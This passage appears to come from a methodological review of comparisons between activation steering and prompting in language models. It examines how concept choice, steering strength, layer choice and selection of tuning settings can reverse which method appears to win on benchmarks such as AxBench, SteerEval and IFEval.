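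The sociologists settled on discrimination as the question and worked out which control variables that question required. They then ran a multiverse analysis, which tested all 486 combinations of the options they considered reasonable. Every odds ratio was above 1, with a median of 1.28. The standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the original teams.

This is good evidence that a precise question reduces disagreement, but the comparison overstates the reduction. Two imprecise estimates near 3, out of the original 29, account for much of the teams' standard deviation of 0.45, which falls to about 0.18 without them. The verdicts on significance were as divided as before: 68 per cent of the 486 models gave a significant result, against 69 per cent of the original teams. The clearer question therefore helped much more with estimating the size of the difference than with deciding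 whether it was significant.

The sociologists also warn that consistent results can be wrong. For example, the football data did not record how many minutes each player spent on the pitch. All 486 models lacked that information, so they could agree and still share an error caused by leaving it out.

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) raised a similar objection to the immigration study, which combined two main measures of immigration with six measures of policy support. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agreed that hypotheses need care but defended the design as typical of social research, where a researcher starts with a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. The original analysis by Breznau and colleagues accounted for the choice of survey question and immigration measure, yet most of the variation remained unexplained.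 In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, agents also disagreed even when told exactly what to estimate. Vague questions seem to explain a substantial part of the disagreement in some of these studies, but not all of it.

The question "Does steering work better than prompting?" is at least as vague as the football question. It doesn't specify what the user wants the model to do, how much loss of quality the user will accept, or how much effort has gone into the prompt.

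### Which choices count

Even when a question is precise, the possible analyses are not all equally informative. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (2021), the psychologists Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad distinguish three situations. Two analyses may be equivalent, one may be clearly better justified than the other, or researchers may not yet know whether one is better.

AxBench can illustrate all three. It uses five instructions to pick the strength and another five to score the result. The split is arbitrary, so the options are equivalent, and if the winner changed with the split, the result would be fragile. Choosing the strength on the same instructions used for the final score would be clearly worse, since it would inflate the score of any method with a strength to adjust. If the winner changed under that procedure, that would be a reason to avoid the procedure, not to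 doubt the original result. It is less certain whether to combine the three ratings by a harmonic mean or an ordinary average. That depends on how far good prose can make up for a missing concept, and users may reasonably differ. In such cases, researchers should report both results.

In the brain-imaging study, for two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps that were the opposite of everyone else's. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues traced four of these to models that did not separate the response to potential gains from the brain's general response to the task. Those four teams had made an error, so counting their maps as legitimate disagreement would overstate how much analysts legitimately disagree.

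People can also disagree about which options are valid. Gao and Xiao had an AI agent rate 1,857 options for the analysis of ten published management studies. It judged 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. In three of the ten studies, the options it judged invalid included one that the original researchers had used for their main result. The agent rated the options before anyone had computed the alternative results, which is a sensible precaution because an analyst who knows which options favour a method may find reasons to prefer them.

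### When a choice can reverse a ranking

Many choices change scores without changing which method wins. If a strict judge lowers every method's score by 0.3, the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only if a choice affects one method more than the other. This difference in effect is called the method-by-choice interaction.

Suppose that two judges score the same answers from a prompted model and a steered model:

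| | Prompting | Steering | Prompting's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Judge B | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| Change from A to B | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

The interaction is the change in prompting's lead, here −0.15. Prompting originally led by 0.10, so this change puts steering ahead by 0.05. If judge B had taken 0.20 off both scores, the interaction would have been zero and prompting would still have led by 0.10. If prompting had lost 0.05 and steering 0.20, the interaction would have been +0.15 and prompting's lead would have grown to 0.25.

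If L is one method's lead over the other under one option and I is the interaction, its lead under the other option is L + I. When L is positive, the choice of option reverses the ranking only if I is below −L, meaning that the interaction favours the method that is behind and is larger than the gap between the methods.

The AxBench scores contain a real example of a ranking that reversed between layers. At layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, the steering method ReFT-r1 beat LoRA finetuning by 0.630 to 0.602. At layer 31 it lost by 0.401 to 0.580. Its lead changed from 0.028 to −0.179, an interaction of −0.207, which is about seven times the size of the original lead. ReFT-r1 trailed prompting at both layers, by 0.445 at layer 20 and 0.671 at layer 31. The layer may not fully explain these changes, because AxBench used a different list of concepts at each layer.

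The football study also passes this test fairly well. An odds ratio compares two groups, so anything that affects both equally cancels out. A ratio below 1 would reverse the ranking of the groups, but only two of the 29 teams had estimates that low, and both of their confidence intervals included 1. The analysts' choices affected the size and significance of the difference much more than its direction.

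Researchers applying the test need to check choices together as well as one at a time, because their effects can combine. If prompting leads by 0.10 and each of two choices has an interaction of −0.06, neither choice reverses the ranking alone, but together they change the lead to −0.02 if their effects add up. The immigration study suggests that effects may not simply add up, in which case researchers have to run the combinations to find the result.

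Interactions are also harder to measure than gaps because they involve four scores instead of two. If each score has an independent standard error of 0.02, the standard error is about 0.028 for the gap and 0.04 for the interaction, so an apparent interaction of −0.05 could easily be noise. Researchers can improve precision by testing both methods on the same concepts and instructions, because much of the noise is then shared and cancels out.

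### Where the analogy with steering is weak

Every team in the football study analysed the same data on red cards. Steering researchers usually generate new answers for each paper, and they often build new vectors, write new prompts or pick new concepts as well. When two steering papers disagree, the cause may be an analytic choice, chance in which answers were sampled, or a real difference between the vectors, prompts or concepts. The spread between papers is therefore not comparable to the spread between teams in a many-analyst study.

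The analogy is closest for choices made after the answers are generated. A researcher can score saved answers with another judge, or combine the ratings with another formula, and be sure that nothing else has changed. Changing the concepts, the steering strength or the prompt requires new answers. To tell the effect of such a choice from noise, the researcher also has to repeat the original setting and see how much its scores vary between runs.

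The teams in the immigration study had nothing to gain from any particular answer, whereas steering researchers have often invented one of the methods they compare and spent more time tuning it than its rivals. Many-analyst studies could therefore understate the problem in steering research. They could also overstate it, because Aczel and colleagues found more agreement on experiments than on observational data, and steering researchers have much more control over their experiments than psychologists do. The rates of disagreement in many-analyst studies therefore give no reliable estimate of the rate in steering research.

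## Does the winner depend on which concepts and tasks are tested?

A comparison that asks models to sound enthusiastic may have a different winner from one that asks them to use the word "hooray", even with the same models, methods and judge. The clearest evidence comes from studies that vary the concepts while keeping most of the procedure the same. In several of them the winner changes, mainly because the choice of concepts affects steering much more than it affects prompting.

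### From a general trait to an exact phrase

Xu and colleagues' 72 concepts make up SteerEval, a March 2026 benchmark that varies how specific the request is. In each domain (personality, sentiment and language features), the request is for a general trait at the first level, a particular way of expressing it at the second, and an exact string at the third. One personality example goes from autonomy to autonomy expressed through self-directed choice to the term "self-authored". A sentiment example goes from enthusiasm to celebratory emphasis to the word "hooray".

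Each combination of domain and level has eight concepts, each with 70 pairs of training answers, 5 validation questions and 30 test questions. The two answers in a pair differ as little as possible apart from the concept, and a language model rewrote the questions so that their wording would not suggest the concept. Xu and colleagues tested three models, steering each at a single layer. The table averages the composite scores, which here run from 0 to 4, over the three domains. The prompts contain instructions but no examples.

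| Model | Level | Prompting | Difference in means | RePS | No control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | General trait | 2.96 | 3.00 | 3.02 | 1.19 |
| | Way of expressing it | 3.21 | 2.85 | 2.72 | 1.18 |
| | Exact string | 3.12 | 0.09 | 1.92 | 0.07 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | General trait | 2.75 | 2.69 | 2.79 | 0.83 |
| | Way of expressing it | 2.84 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 0.92 |
| | Exact string | 3.11 | 0.14 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
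| Llama-3.1-8B | General trait | 2.85 | 2.68 | 2.87 | 0.94 |
| | Way of expressing it | 3.12 | 2.83 | 2.78 | 0.96 |
| | Exact string | 2.72 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

For general traits, steering and prompting perform about equally well. At the second level, prompting leads on every model, but never by more than 0.5. For exact strings, difference in means does barely better than the unmodified model. Control degrades almost entirely at this last step, though Xu and colleagues describe it as degrading at finer levels.

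At the second level of the personality domain, RePS beats the prompt on all three models (3.48 to 3.21 on Gemma, 3.16 to 2.70 on Qwen and 3.29 to 3.14 on Llama), although the averages don't show this. It loses on all three models in the other two domains. With three worked examples added to the prompt, RePS stays ahead only on Gemma.

In their text, Xu and colleagues give slightly different figures for Gemma because they include a fourth domain, reasoning patterns, whose scores are in the appendix. In these averages, difference in means falls from 2.76 at the general level to 0.07 for exact strings, while prompting stays near 3. Adding the fourth domain changes the winner at the general level, where difference in means leads prompting by 3.00 to 2.96 across three domains but trails by 2.76 to 2.99 across four.

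A lead of 0.04 is probably noise, because if the scores for individual concepts had a standard deviation of 0.6, an average over 24 concepts would have a standard error of about 0.12. But a reader who looked only at which method scored higher would draw opposite conclusions from two averages of the same experiment.

The fourth domain also counts against the idea that steering does well on general concepts because they are general. Its first level contains requests like applying deductive reasoning, which are as general as a request for autonomy. At that level, difference-in-means steering scores between 1.50 and 2.04 on the three models, while the prompt scores between 3.08 and 3.43.

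The overall result therefore depends on the mix of concepts. On Gemma, moving from general traits to exact strings changes the lead of difference in means over prompting from 0.04 to −3.03, an interaction of about −3.07. In a set of general traits from the three main domains, replacing roughly one concept in 80 with an exact string would erase the lead. SteerEval gives each level a third of the concepts, which is reasonable for studying levels, but nothing suggests that exact strings make up a third of what users want.

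### Why a fixed direction might miss a phrase

Xu and colleagues borrow their three levels from the vision scientist David Marr. They suggest that finer levels require deeper processing, which could explain why a vector that conveys enthusiasm would fail to produce "hooray". A more mechanical explanation also seems plausible, although SteerEval does not test it.

A model can express a trait in many ways and at many points in an answer, so a small push towards it at every token adds up. If enthusiastic words have a combined probability of 2 per cent at each token, a steering vector that multiplies their odds by 10 raises this to about 17 per cent, which is enough to make a 100-token answer visibly enthusiastic. But if "hooray" has a probability of one in a million at each token, the same push raises it to only one in 100,000, so the word has about a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in the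 answer. A much stronger push could make the word appear, but it would continue at every later token, and the model might repeat the word or become incoherent.

The way the vector is built may make this worse. If difference in means averages over all the tokens of an answer, a three-token phrase in a 60-token answer makes up only a twentieth of the tokens averaged. RePS also adds a fixed vector but learns it by training, and it scores 1.92 on Gemma, compared with 0.09 for difference in means. Some of the failure must therefore come from how researchers find the direction, not from the use of a single direction. Prompting still leads RePS by a wide margin, which fits Heyman and Vandeputte's finding that prompts act strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others.

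Two features of the experiment complicate this explanation. First, Xu and colleagues told the language model that wrote the exact-string concepts to choose features that would rarely appear without a request. The third level is therefore both more specific and rarer than the first, and the results cannot separate the effects of specificity and rarity. A test with common strings, such as "for example", would help. Second, for 18 of the 24 exact strings on Gemma, the search for a steering strength selected 1, the lowest value in the published lists. Presumably no strength produced the phrase on the five validation questions, so the search had no basis for choosing among them. The near-zero scores were thus mostly measured under very weak steering, which is why the model's fluency hardly suffered.

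Xu and colleagues also suggest that the difficulty of fine-grained control helps explain why prompting wins on AxBench. This can be only part of the explanation, because AxBench's concepts are mostly narrow topics, such as rental services, which seem closer to SteerEval's second level than to its third. At the second level, difference in means trails prompting on Gemma by 9 per cent of the scale, but on AxBench, at the same layer of the same model, it trails by 38 per cent. AxBench's task is also odder, since the model has to work the topic into an answer to an unrelated request.

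### Topics, truthfulness, personality and emotion

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, from October 2026, compares kinds of concept instead of levels of detail. It introduces contrastive covariance steering, which is meant to remove accidental features of the training texts from the steering vector. For example, if most of the texts that express surprise are about travel, a difference-in-means vector will also represent travel.

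The new method starts from the average activation for the target concept, μₜ, and subtracts the average over all the concepts in the set, μ. It then looks for directions along which activations for the target concept are widely spread around μ and those for the other concepts are not. In matrix form, it computes

A = Sₜ − r S̄

where Sₜ measures the spread of the target concept's activations, S̄ is the average of the same measure over the other concepts, and r sets how heavily to penalise shared variation. The method keeps the k leading eigenvectors of A, which are the directions that score best on this difference, and discards the part of μₜ − μ that lies outside them.

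For example, let μₜ − μ = (1, 2), where the first entry represents surprise and the second represents travel. Suppose the spread along the first direction is 3 for the target and 1 for the other concepts, and the spread along the second is 5 for the target and 9 for the others. With r = 1, the two directions score 2 and −4. If the method keeps only the higher-scoring direction, the steering vector becomes (1, 0) and loses its travel component.

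The experiments cover 50 AxBench topics, truthfulness, the Big Five personality traits and a set of basic emotions. For Gemma-2-9B the results were:

| Domain | Scale | No control | Prompting | Difference in means | Contrastive covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench topics | 0–2 | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Truthfulness | 0–100 | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
| Personality | 0–100 | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
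| Emotion | 0–100 | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |

On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, too, prompting beats the new method only on topics. On Llama, the new method scores 80.3 to prompting's 58.7 on truthfulness and 83.1 to 75.2 on personality, but 0.78 to 0.97 on topics.

On Gemma, plain difference in means also beats prompting in all three non-topic domains (truthfulness, personality and emotion). An analyst who tested only those domains would have concluded that even the simplest steering method was better than prompting on this model. The result does not carry over to the other models. On Llama, difference in means ties with prompting on personality, at 75.2, and loses on emotion, scoring 58.6 against 74.3 for prompting. On Qwen, it loses on both personality and emotion.

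One of the new method's wins over prompting depends on tuning. On Qwen, it scores 86.3 on personality against prompting's 85.8 when k and r are tuned for each concept, but only 84.2 with the suggested default settings.

Prompt wording and scoring, as well as the concepts themselves, may explain why the winner changed between domains. Prompting used a short instruction, such as "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses". That wording makes sense for a topic, but on Gemma, truthfulness was lower with prompting than with no control (71.9 against 79.5). A better-worded request for truthful answers might have done better. AxBench topics received the usual composite score, whereas for personality and emotion each method got its highest trait rating among settings that kept fluency and relevance above 85 out of 100. Researchers can search for that setting when a method has an adjustable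 strength, but not when it is a single prompt.

In other work on honesty and values, steering has no consistent advantage. *AntiPaSTO* reports a steering method that beats prompting on five of six values with Gemma-3-1B. That model has only about a billion parameters, so weak instruction-following may explain part of the result. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* finds a steering direction that raises the honesty rate on one test from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent, and attributes such success mainly to well-chosen training examples. But it cites an evaluation by Wang and colleagues in which prompting and finetuning beat steering on honesty.

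The task can matter even when the concepts stay the same. The paper on contrastive covariance includes 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B about five AxBench concepts, including islands and the texture of materials. At the start, 93 per cent of steered replies and 91 per cent of prompted ones expressed the concept and were reasonably fluent. By the end, the figures had fallen to 80 and 71 per cent. The system prompt's influence faded as the conversation grew, while the steering vector was still applied at every token.

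This is a sensible reason to prefer steering for long conversations, but the evidence is limited. Each method had 30 conversations, and the final figures average three turns from each, so a 9-point difference could be partly chance. The measure also left out relevance to the user's question, on which steering often does worst.

### Easier labels or better features?

In a rebuttal published in May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen changed the concepts to give SAEs a fairer test. They replaced AxBench's feature descriptions with tags from eleven Stack Exchange sites, covering subjects from cooking to physics, and looked for features that matched the tags.

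Their procedure treats each feature as a detector for a tag. It predicts that a post has the tag if the feature is active on more than a set share of the post's tokens. With a threshold of 10 per cent, a feature paired with "baseball" would predict that tag for a post if it were active on 12 of the post's 100 tokens. The procedure then scores each pairing of feature and tag by how many of the predictions are right and how many of the tagged posts the feature finds. It drops tags with few posts and features that seem unlikely to steer, and keeps the 50 best pairs.

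With these pairs, SAE steering of Gemma-2-9B came close to LoRA's AxBench score of about 0.6 on several sites. Prompting also improved with the new labels and stayed ahead.

The comparison with LoRA somewhat favors the SAEs, because the LoRA scores come from AxBench's original concepts, not from the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting did better on the tags, so LoRA might have done better too. The results support the claim that SAEs can steer much better than AxBench suggested, but they are weak evidence that SAEs match finetuning when both are tested on the same concepts.

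The improvement has two possible causes. A label like "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many of AxBench's descriptions, and easier for a judge to recognise, which should help every method. Choosing features that match their labels should help only the SAE.

Jørgensen and Hansen offer two pieces of evidence that the features matter. The gap between SAE steering and prompting on the concept rating is wide with the original labels but nearly disappears with the new pairs. If easier labels had helped both methods equally, the gap would have stayed the same. They also compared random features with those their procedure selected, using the original descriptions for both, and the selected features still steered better.

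This second comparison removes the effect of the new labels, but the selected features may still involve easier concepts. A feature that matches the tag "baseball" probably had a simple original description too. If prompting also did better on the selected features' original descriptions, some of the gain would come from simplicity. Better features probably account for a good part of the improvement, but the share is hard to estimate.

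To test whether a feature is likely to steer, Jørgensen and Hansen used the output score from *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025). They found that the score brought only a modest improvement, and that selecting features only by how well they detect a tag kept most of the benefit.

That is surprising, because AxBench had also tried replacing features with better detectors and had seen no gain in steering. The results may differ because only Jørgensen and Hansen were free to drop concepts. They started with a large pool of tags and kept only the best matches, whereas Wu, Arora and colleagues had to find a feature for every one of their 500 concepts, including any that the SAE represented badly. Jørgensen and Hansen's result suggests that some SAE features steer well, but it is much weaker evidence that a user with a particular concept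 in mind will find a feature for it. Their method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well, in a test that used a different family of SAEs.

### Instructions that need a number

The effect of narrowing a set of concepts or tasks is easiest to measure when everything else stays fixed, as in one part of Heyman and Vandeputte's IFEval experiment. They tested 12 types of format instruction, then recalculated the averages without five of them. Four of the five specify a number of sections, bullet points, highlighted passages or words in capitals, and the fifth specifies a phrase to end with. The other seven, such as avoiding commas or writing in lower case, need no such detail.

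The table gives the percentage of instructions followed, for prompting and for the all-layer PSR method trained to make the desired answers more probable.

| Model | Prompting, 12 types | PSR, 12 types | Prompting, 7 types | PSR, 7 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 78.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 68.7 | 67.8 | 77.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 61.1 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 71.9 | 85.4 | 78.1 |

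The exclusion shifts the comparison towards steering by 6 to 15 points on every model, which raises the number of models on which PSR wins from one to three. Mistral-7B changes winner with a shift of 6.0 points because prompting had led by only 0.7. Prompting still wins on Gemma-2-9B, where it had led by 13.8 points and the shift is 6.5.

Because each type of instruction has equal weight, the methods' scores on the five excluded types can be calculated from the averages. PSR followed between 50 and 63 per cent of those instructions, and prompting between 60 and 86 per cent. The steered model therefore complied at least half the time without having information about which number or phrase the user wanted. Presumably its usual number of sections or bullet points was often acceptable. Excluding these types removed tasks on which steering was weak but did not always fail.

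### When is it reasonable to narrow the set?

Leaving out concepts narrows the question, which is acceptable if the conclusion is narrowed too. Heyman and Vandeputte handle this well. They explain why they excluded some concepts, publish averages with and without them, and still conclude that prompting is stronger on IFEval. The results without those concepts support a more limited claim, that on most of the models tested, the steering method is better at enforcing format rules that need no further detail.

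It also helps if a user can apply the exclusion in advance. Anyone can tell whether an instruction contains a number, so a developer can decide which of the two averages is relevant. The selection by Jørgensen and Hansen is harder to apply, because checking whether a concept has a good SAE feature requires searching labelled data. This difficulty doesn't matter much for testing whether SAE features can have the effects their labels imply, but it matters a lot for choosing a method for an arbitrary concept.

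A rule that excludes test cases because of one method's known weakness deserves particular suspicion, even when there is a good technical reason for it. Excluding instructions that a vector cannot represent removes cases where prompting has an advantage, but no comparable rule removes cases where prompting struggles, such as long conversations in which the model drifts away from its instructions. A researcher who invented the steering method will naturally notice tests that are unfair to steering sooner than tests that are unfair to prompting.

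However, the original concepts are not necessarily the right ones to test. AxBench took its 500 concepts from descriptions of SAE features rather than from what people want from language models, and SteerEval's exact strings are rare by design. A developer who needs the word "hooray" in every answer could add it with a script instead of steering or prompting. Dropping such concepts because nobody would use steering for them is easier to justify than dropping them because steering did badly, even though the resulting averages would be the same.

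## Does the winner depend on how strongly the model is steered?

A prompt has no steering strength, so the choice of strength changes only the steering score. The whole effect is therefore a method-by-choice interaction, and it can be large. In one experiment on personality traits, the same vector in the same model either narrowly beats prompting or scores less than half as high as prompting, depending on how coherent the steered answers have to be.

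### What happens as the strength rises

AxBench's natural selection example also shows the effect of strength. Wu and colleagues print three answers from a model steered with ReFT-r1 towards positive sentiments. At a setting of 0.2, the answer leaves out the concept. At 1.0, it describes a meadow of birds whose calls bring joy, and still connects this to evolution. At 1.2, it writes about picnics, laughter and music and never mentions natural selection. Raising the strength by a fifth was enough to lose the subject. (The ratings printed with the last answer are identical to those for the first and fit the first much better, so they are probably a copying error.)

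The averages show a similar trade-off. For every steering method in AxBench, answers became less relevant to the instruction as steering strength rose. The concept rating mostly kept rising at later layers, but at earlier layers it rose and then fell, presumably because very strong steering garbles the text so badly that the concept disappears too. The composite score therefore tends to peak at an intermediate strength.

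AxBench sets α by multiplying a steering factor by the highest activation of the concept's direction in a set of texts. If the highest activation is 30 and the factor is 0.4, α is 12. This puts different concepts on a roughly common scale, but the best factor still differs between concepts and between methods. In the natural selection example, the SAE answer that mixes biology with celebration used a factor of 4, which would presumably have made ReFT-r1 produce nonsense.

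### One strength for all concepts, or one for each?

Suppose a researcher tries four strengths on two concepts and gets these composite scores:

| Strength | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Concept B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

If both concepts must share one strength, the best strength is 2, and steering averages 0.80. If each concept has its own strength, steering averages 1.20. A prompting score of 1.00 would therefore beat steering with a shared strength but lose to steering with separate ones. Both rules are defensible, because a developer who steers one model towards one trait can tune the strength, while someone who offers users thousands of concepts may need a setting that works without tuning.

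AxBench selects a steering strength for each concept, while Yang and colleagues' rerun used one strength for each method. Heyman and Vandeputte used three rules in a single paper. On AxBench, they followed the benchmark's own procedure. On personality traits, they searched for the strength that gave a chosen level of coherence. On IFEval's format instructions, they fixed the strength at 1 because a rival steering method sets its own strength for each input and they did not want to tune the other methods against it.

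There was a reason to set the steering strength, α, to 1, since the vectors were trained on successful answers with α at about 1, but this may have been too weak for some methods. At strength 1, fixed vectors at every layer of Gemma-2-9B, trained to match the prompt's activations, raised the share of instructions followed only from 11.4 to 19.0 per cent. Coherence stayed at about 97 out of 100, so a higher strength could apparently have been used. On AxBench, where the strength was tuned for each concept, the same method on the same model scored 1.053, level with prompting at 1.054. The tasks are too different to tell how much of the contrast comes from the strength.

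### What AxBench did

The two accounts of AxBench's procedure conflict. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, and they present their own choice of a separate strength for each feature as a change.

AxBench, however, did tune the steering strength for each concept. Wu and colleagues state that they selected the factor with the highest composite score "independently for every concept" and separately for each method. They also plot the distribution of the factors chosen for each method, which would make little sense if each method had only one. Jørgensen and Hansen's per-concept tuning therefore cannot explain their higher SAE scores.

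AxBench chooses among its 14 factors using five answers for each. Jørgensen and Hansen divide their 20 instructions into four groups, choose the strength on three and test it on the fourth, and repeat this until each group has been the test group. They therefore base each choice on 15 answers, which makes a poor choice less likely.

### One vector, two verdicts

Heyman and Vandeputte's persona experiment shows most clearly how the winner can depend on how strongly the model is steered. They tuned their methods on two traits, apathy and humour, and then steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination (making up facts). Each method produced ten answers to each of 20 questions. A judge rated how coherent each answer was and how strongly it expressed the trait, which they call trait alignment, both on a scale that can be read as 0 to 100.

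They chose a target coherence and searched for the steering strength that produced it, rather than the strength with the best combined score. The search starts at 5, the midpoint of the range from 0 to 10. If the answers are more coherent than the target, it continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. After several rounds, it has one strength that gives coherence just above the target and one that gives coherence just below, and it interpolates between their trait scores. For example, if trait alignment is 70 at coherence 84 and 80 at coherence 76, the estimate at coherence 80 is 75.

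Heyman and Vandeputte used two targets, a coherence of 80 and the average coherence of the prompted model's answers. The table gives trait alignment at both. PSR is their method for imitating a prompt. All the methods except difference in means learned to match the prompt's activations.

| Model | Steering method | At coherence 80 | At prompting's coherence | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Difference in means, one layer | 74.8 | 34.8 | 71.6 |
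| | PSR, one layer | 83.3 | 60.9 | |
| | Fixed vectors, all layers | 96.1 | 83.6 | |
| | PSR, all layers | 96.8 | 83.9 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Difference in means, one layer | 49.8 | 30.2 | 95.7 |
| | PSR, one layer | 98.8 | 74.7 | |
| | Fixed vectors, all layers | 98.9 | 91.3 | |
| | PSR, all layers | 99.2 | 96.4 | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Difference in means, one layer | 46.1 | 28.9 | 91.5 |
| | PSR, one layer | 91.1 | 66.8 | |
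| | Fixed vectors, all layers | 98.9 | 95.8 | |
| | PSR, all layers | 98.6 | 92.5 | |

The first row supports two opposite conclusions. At coherence 80, difference in means scores 74.8 on Qwen and prompting scores 71.6, so a researcher could report that even the simplest steering method beats prompting. At prompting's own coherence, difference in means scores 34.8, so the researcher could report that prompting is twice as effective. The model, vector, questions and judge are the same in both comparisons, but steering's lead changes from 3.2 to −36.8, an interaction of −40.0.

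The second comparison matches steering and prompting on coherence. On all three models, steering methods express the trait less at prompting's coherence than at 80, which implies that the prompted answers were more coherent than 80. In the first comparison, steering therefore gains some trait expression by being less coherent than prompting.

A coherence of 80 is still a reasonable target for someone who wants as much of the trait as possible and can accept some rambling. But the prompting score of 71.6 does not show how strongly prompting could produce the trait at that coherence. To find out, a researcher would have to try more extreme instructions until the prompted answers also fell to 80. Heyman and Vandeputte rightly leave the prompting entry blank in their coherence-80 column. In the text, however, they point out that single-layer PSR at coherence 80 beats prompting on Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B,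 although it loses to prompting on both models when coherence is matched.

Steering strength also affects how methods other than difference in means compare with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte's main table covers nine steering methods on three models, or 27 comparisons with prompting. Steering scores higher in 17 of them at a coherence of 80, but in only 7 when its coherence matches prompting's. All-layer PSR beats prompting on every model in both cases, though at matched coherence its lead on the two Llama models is at most 1.0. The matched comparison therefore supports their claim that the best steering method beats prompting on these traits, at least on Qwen, where the lead is 12.3, but it would not support a broader claim that steering generally beats prompting.

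A researcher could also match the methods on trait score and compare their coherence, which makes the same point in terms of lost quality and may be easier for some readers to use. On Qwen, difference in means reaches prompting's trait score of 71.6 only when its coherence has fallen almost to 80.

### The best of 14 noisy scores

When researchers pick the strength with the highest score, some of that score will be luck. Suppose 14 strengths are equally good and each measured score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. The highest measured score will then exceed the true score by about 1.7 standard errors on average. The excess would be about 1.2 standard errors with 5 strengths and about 2.2 with 50.

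This inflation could be large on AxBench's scale. If composite scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 0.8, an average over five answers has a standard error of 0.36, and picking the best of 14 strengths adds about 0.61 to the score. Averaging over 500 concepts does not remove the inflation, because every concept's score is inflated. If the researcher instead chooses one strength for all 500 concepts, each average covers 2,500 answers, so the standard error falls to 0.016 and the inflation to about 0.03. Tuning the strength for each concept therefore needs much stronger safeguards against chance than tuning it once.

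These figures are close to a worst case. If one strength is clearly better than the others, luck affects the choice less. Neighbouring strengths also tend to do well or badly on the same instructions, and this shared noise doesn't favour one strength over another. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the inflation would fall from 1.7 to 1.2 standard errors. Even 1.2 standard errors would add 0.43 in the per-concept example, far more than most of the gaps researchers argue about.

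AxBench avoids this inflation by scoring the chosen strength on separate instructions.

The persona experiment has little of this bias for a different reason. It selects the steering strength to reach a certain level of coherence, not to get the highest trait score, so a trait score that is high by chance does not make a strength more likely to be chosen.

Using held-out instructions creates a smaller problem in the other direction, because a researcher may choose the wrong strength from five noisy answers. Suppose one strength has a true score of 0.8 and another 0.5, and the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.8 at both strengths. With five answers for each, the researcher picks the worse strength about 28 per cent of the time, and the expected score on new instructions is 0.72. With 15 answers for each, as in Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure, the researcher picks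 the worse strength about 15 per cent of the time, and the expected score rises to 0.75.

The figure of 0.72 is a fair estimate for a user who will also tune on five examples. But it understates what the vector can do when tuned well, which is more relevant to claims about what the model's activations represent.

An understatement of this size could affect the closest AxBench results. On the 2B model at layer 10, ReFT-r1 trailed prompting by only 0.065, so a better choice of steering strength might have closed the gap. Difference in means trailed prompting by 0.40 at the same layer of that model and by 0.75 at layer 20 of the 9B model. An unlucky choice of strength based on five instructions is very unlikely to explain those larger gaps.

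### Which layer?

The best steering strength depends on the layer, so researchers need to search over both. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that many concepts look hard to steer only because researchers test them at a fixed layer and a few strengths. "Rank-1" steering here means adding a single vector at a single layer. They studied 20 concepts, including humour, hedging and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, on three models with 2, 27 and 70 billion parameters.

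The best layers for steering differed considerably between concepts, but Robertson and colleagues found that they could predict them without generating any steered text. For each concept, they took 500 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt asked for the concept and the other didn't, and computed the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token. They then measured how similar the directions of these differences were by averaging their pairwise cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Steering was more likely to work well at layers with high averages.

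This is good evidence that tests at a fixed layer can understate steering. We can't infer from it how much AxBench's scores would rise with a better choice of layer, because AxBench uses different concepts and a different score. Even a thorough search doesn't make steering work well for every concept. For some concepts, the direction changes from question to question, so any single vector is a compromise. Robertson and colleagues measure this by dividing the average similarity among differences from the same question by the average among all differences. With averages of 0.6 and 0.5, the ratio is 1.2. Concepts with higher ratios tended to score lower even after a long search (a correlation of −0.46), and they stayed well below prompting.

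Layer choices can also favour one steering method over another. In the IFEval experiment, Heyman and Vandeputte used the layers that had worked best for the competing steering method. On Gemma-2-9B, these ranged from layer 9 for bullet lists to layer 39 for highlighted passages. The same layers may not suit other methods, so single-layer PSR might have done better with a separate search for its best layers.

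Steering at every layer avoids having to choose a layer, and on Qwen it also changes the winner. In the persona experiment, at the same coherence as prompting, a fixed vector trained to match the prompt's activations scores 48.8 at one layer, below prompting's 71.6. Fixed vectors at all layers score 83.6. Letting the strength vary from token to token, which is the main idea behind PSR, adds 12.1 points at one layer but only 0.3 at all layers. For this model, steering at all layers rather than one mattered more than varying the strength, which the experiment was designed to test. The comparison is not quite even, because the all-layer version trains a separate vector for each layer.

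### What a search costs, and who gets one

Searching over steering strengths takes a lot of computation because every setting needs new answers and new ratings. At each AxBench site, testing 14 strengths on ten instructions for each of 500 concepts requires 70,000 answers per steering method. Prompting has 2,500 scored answers, five per concept.

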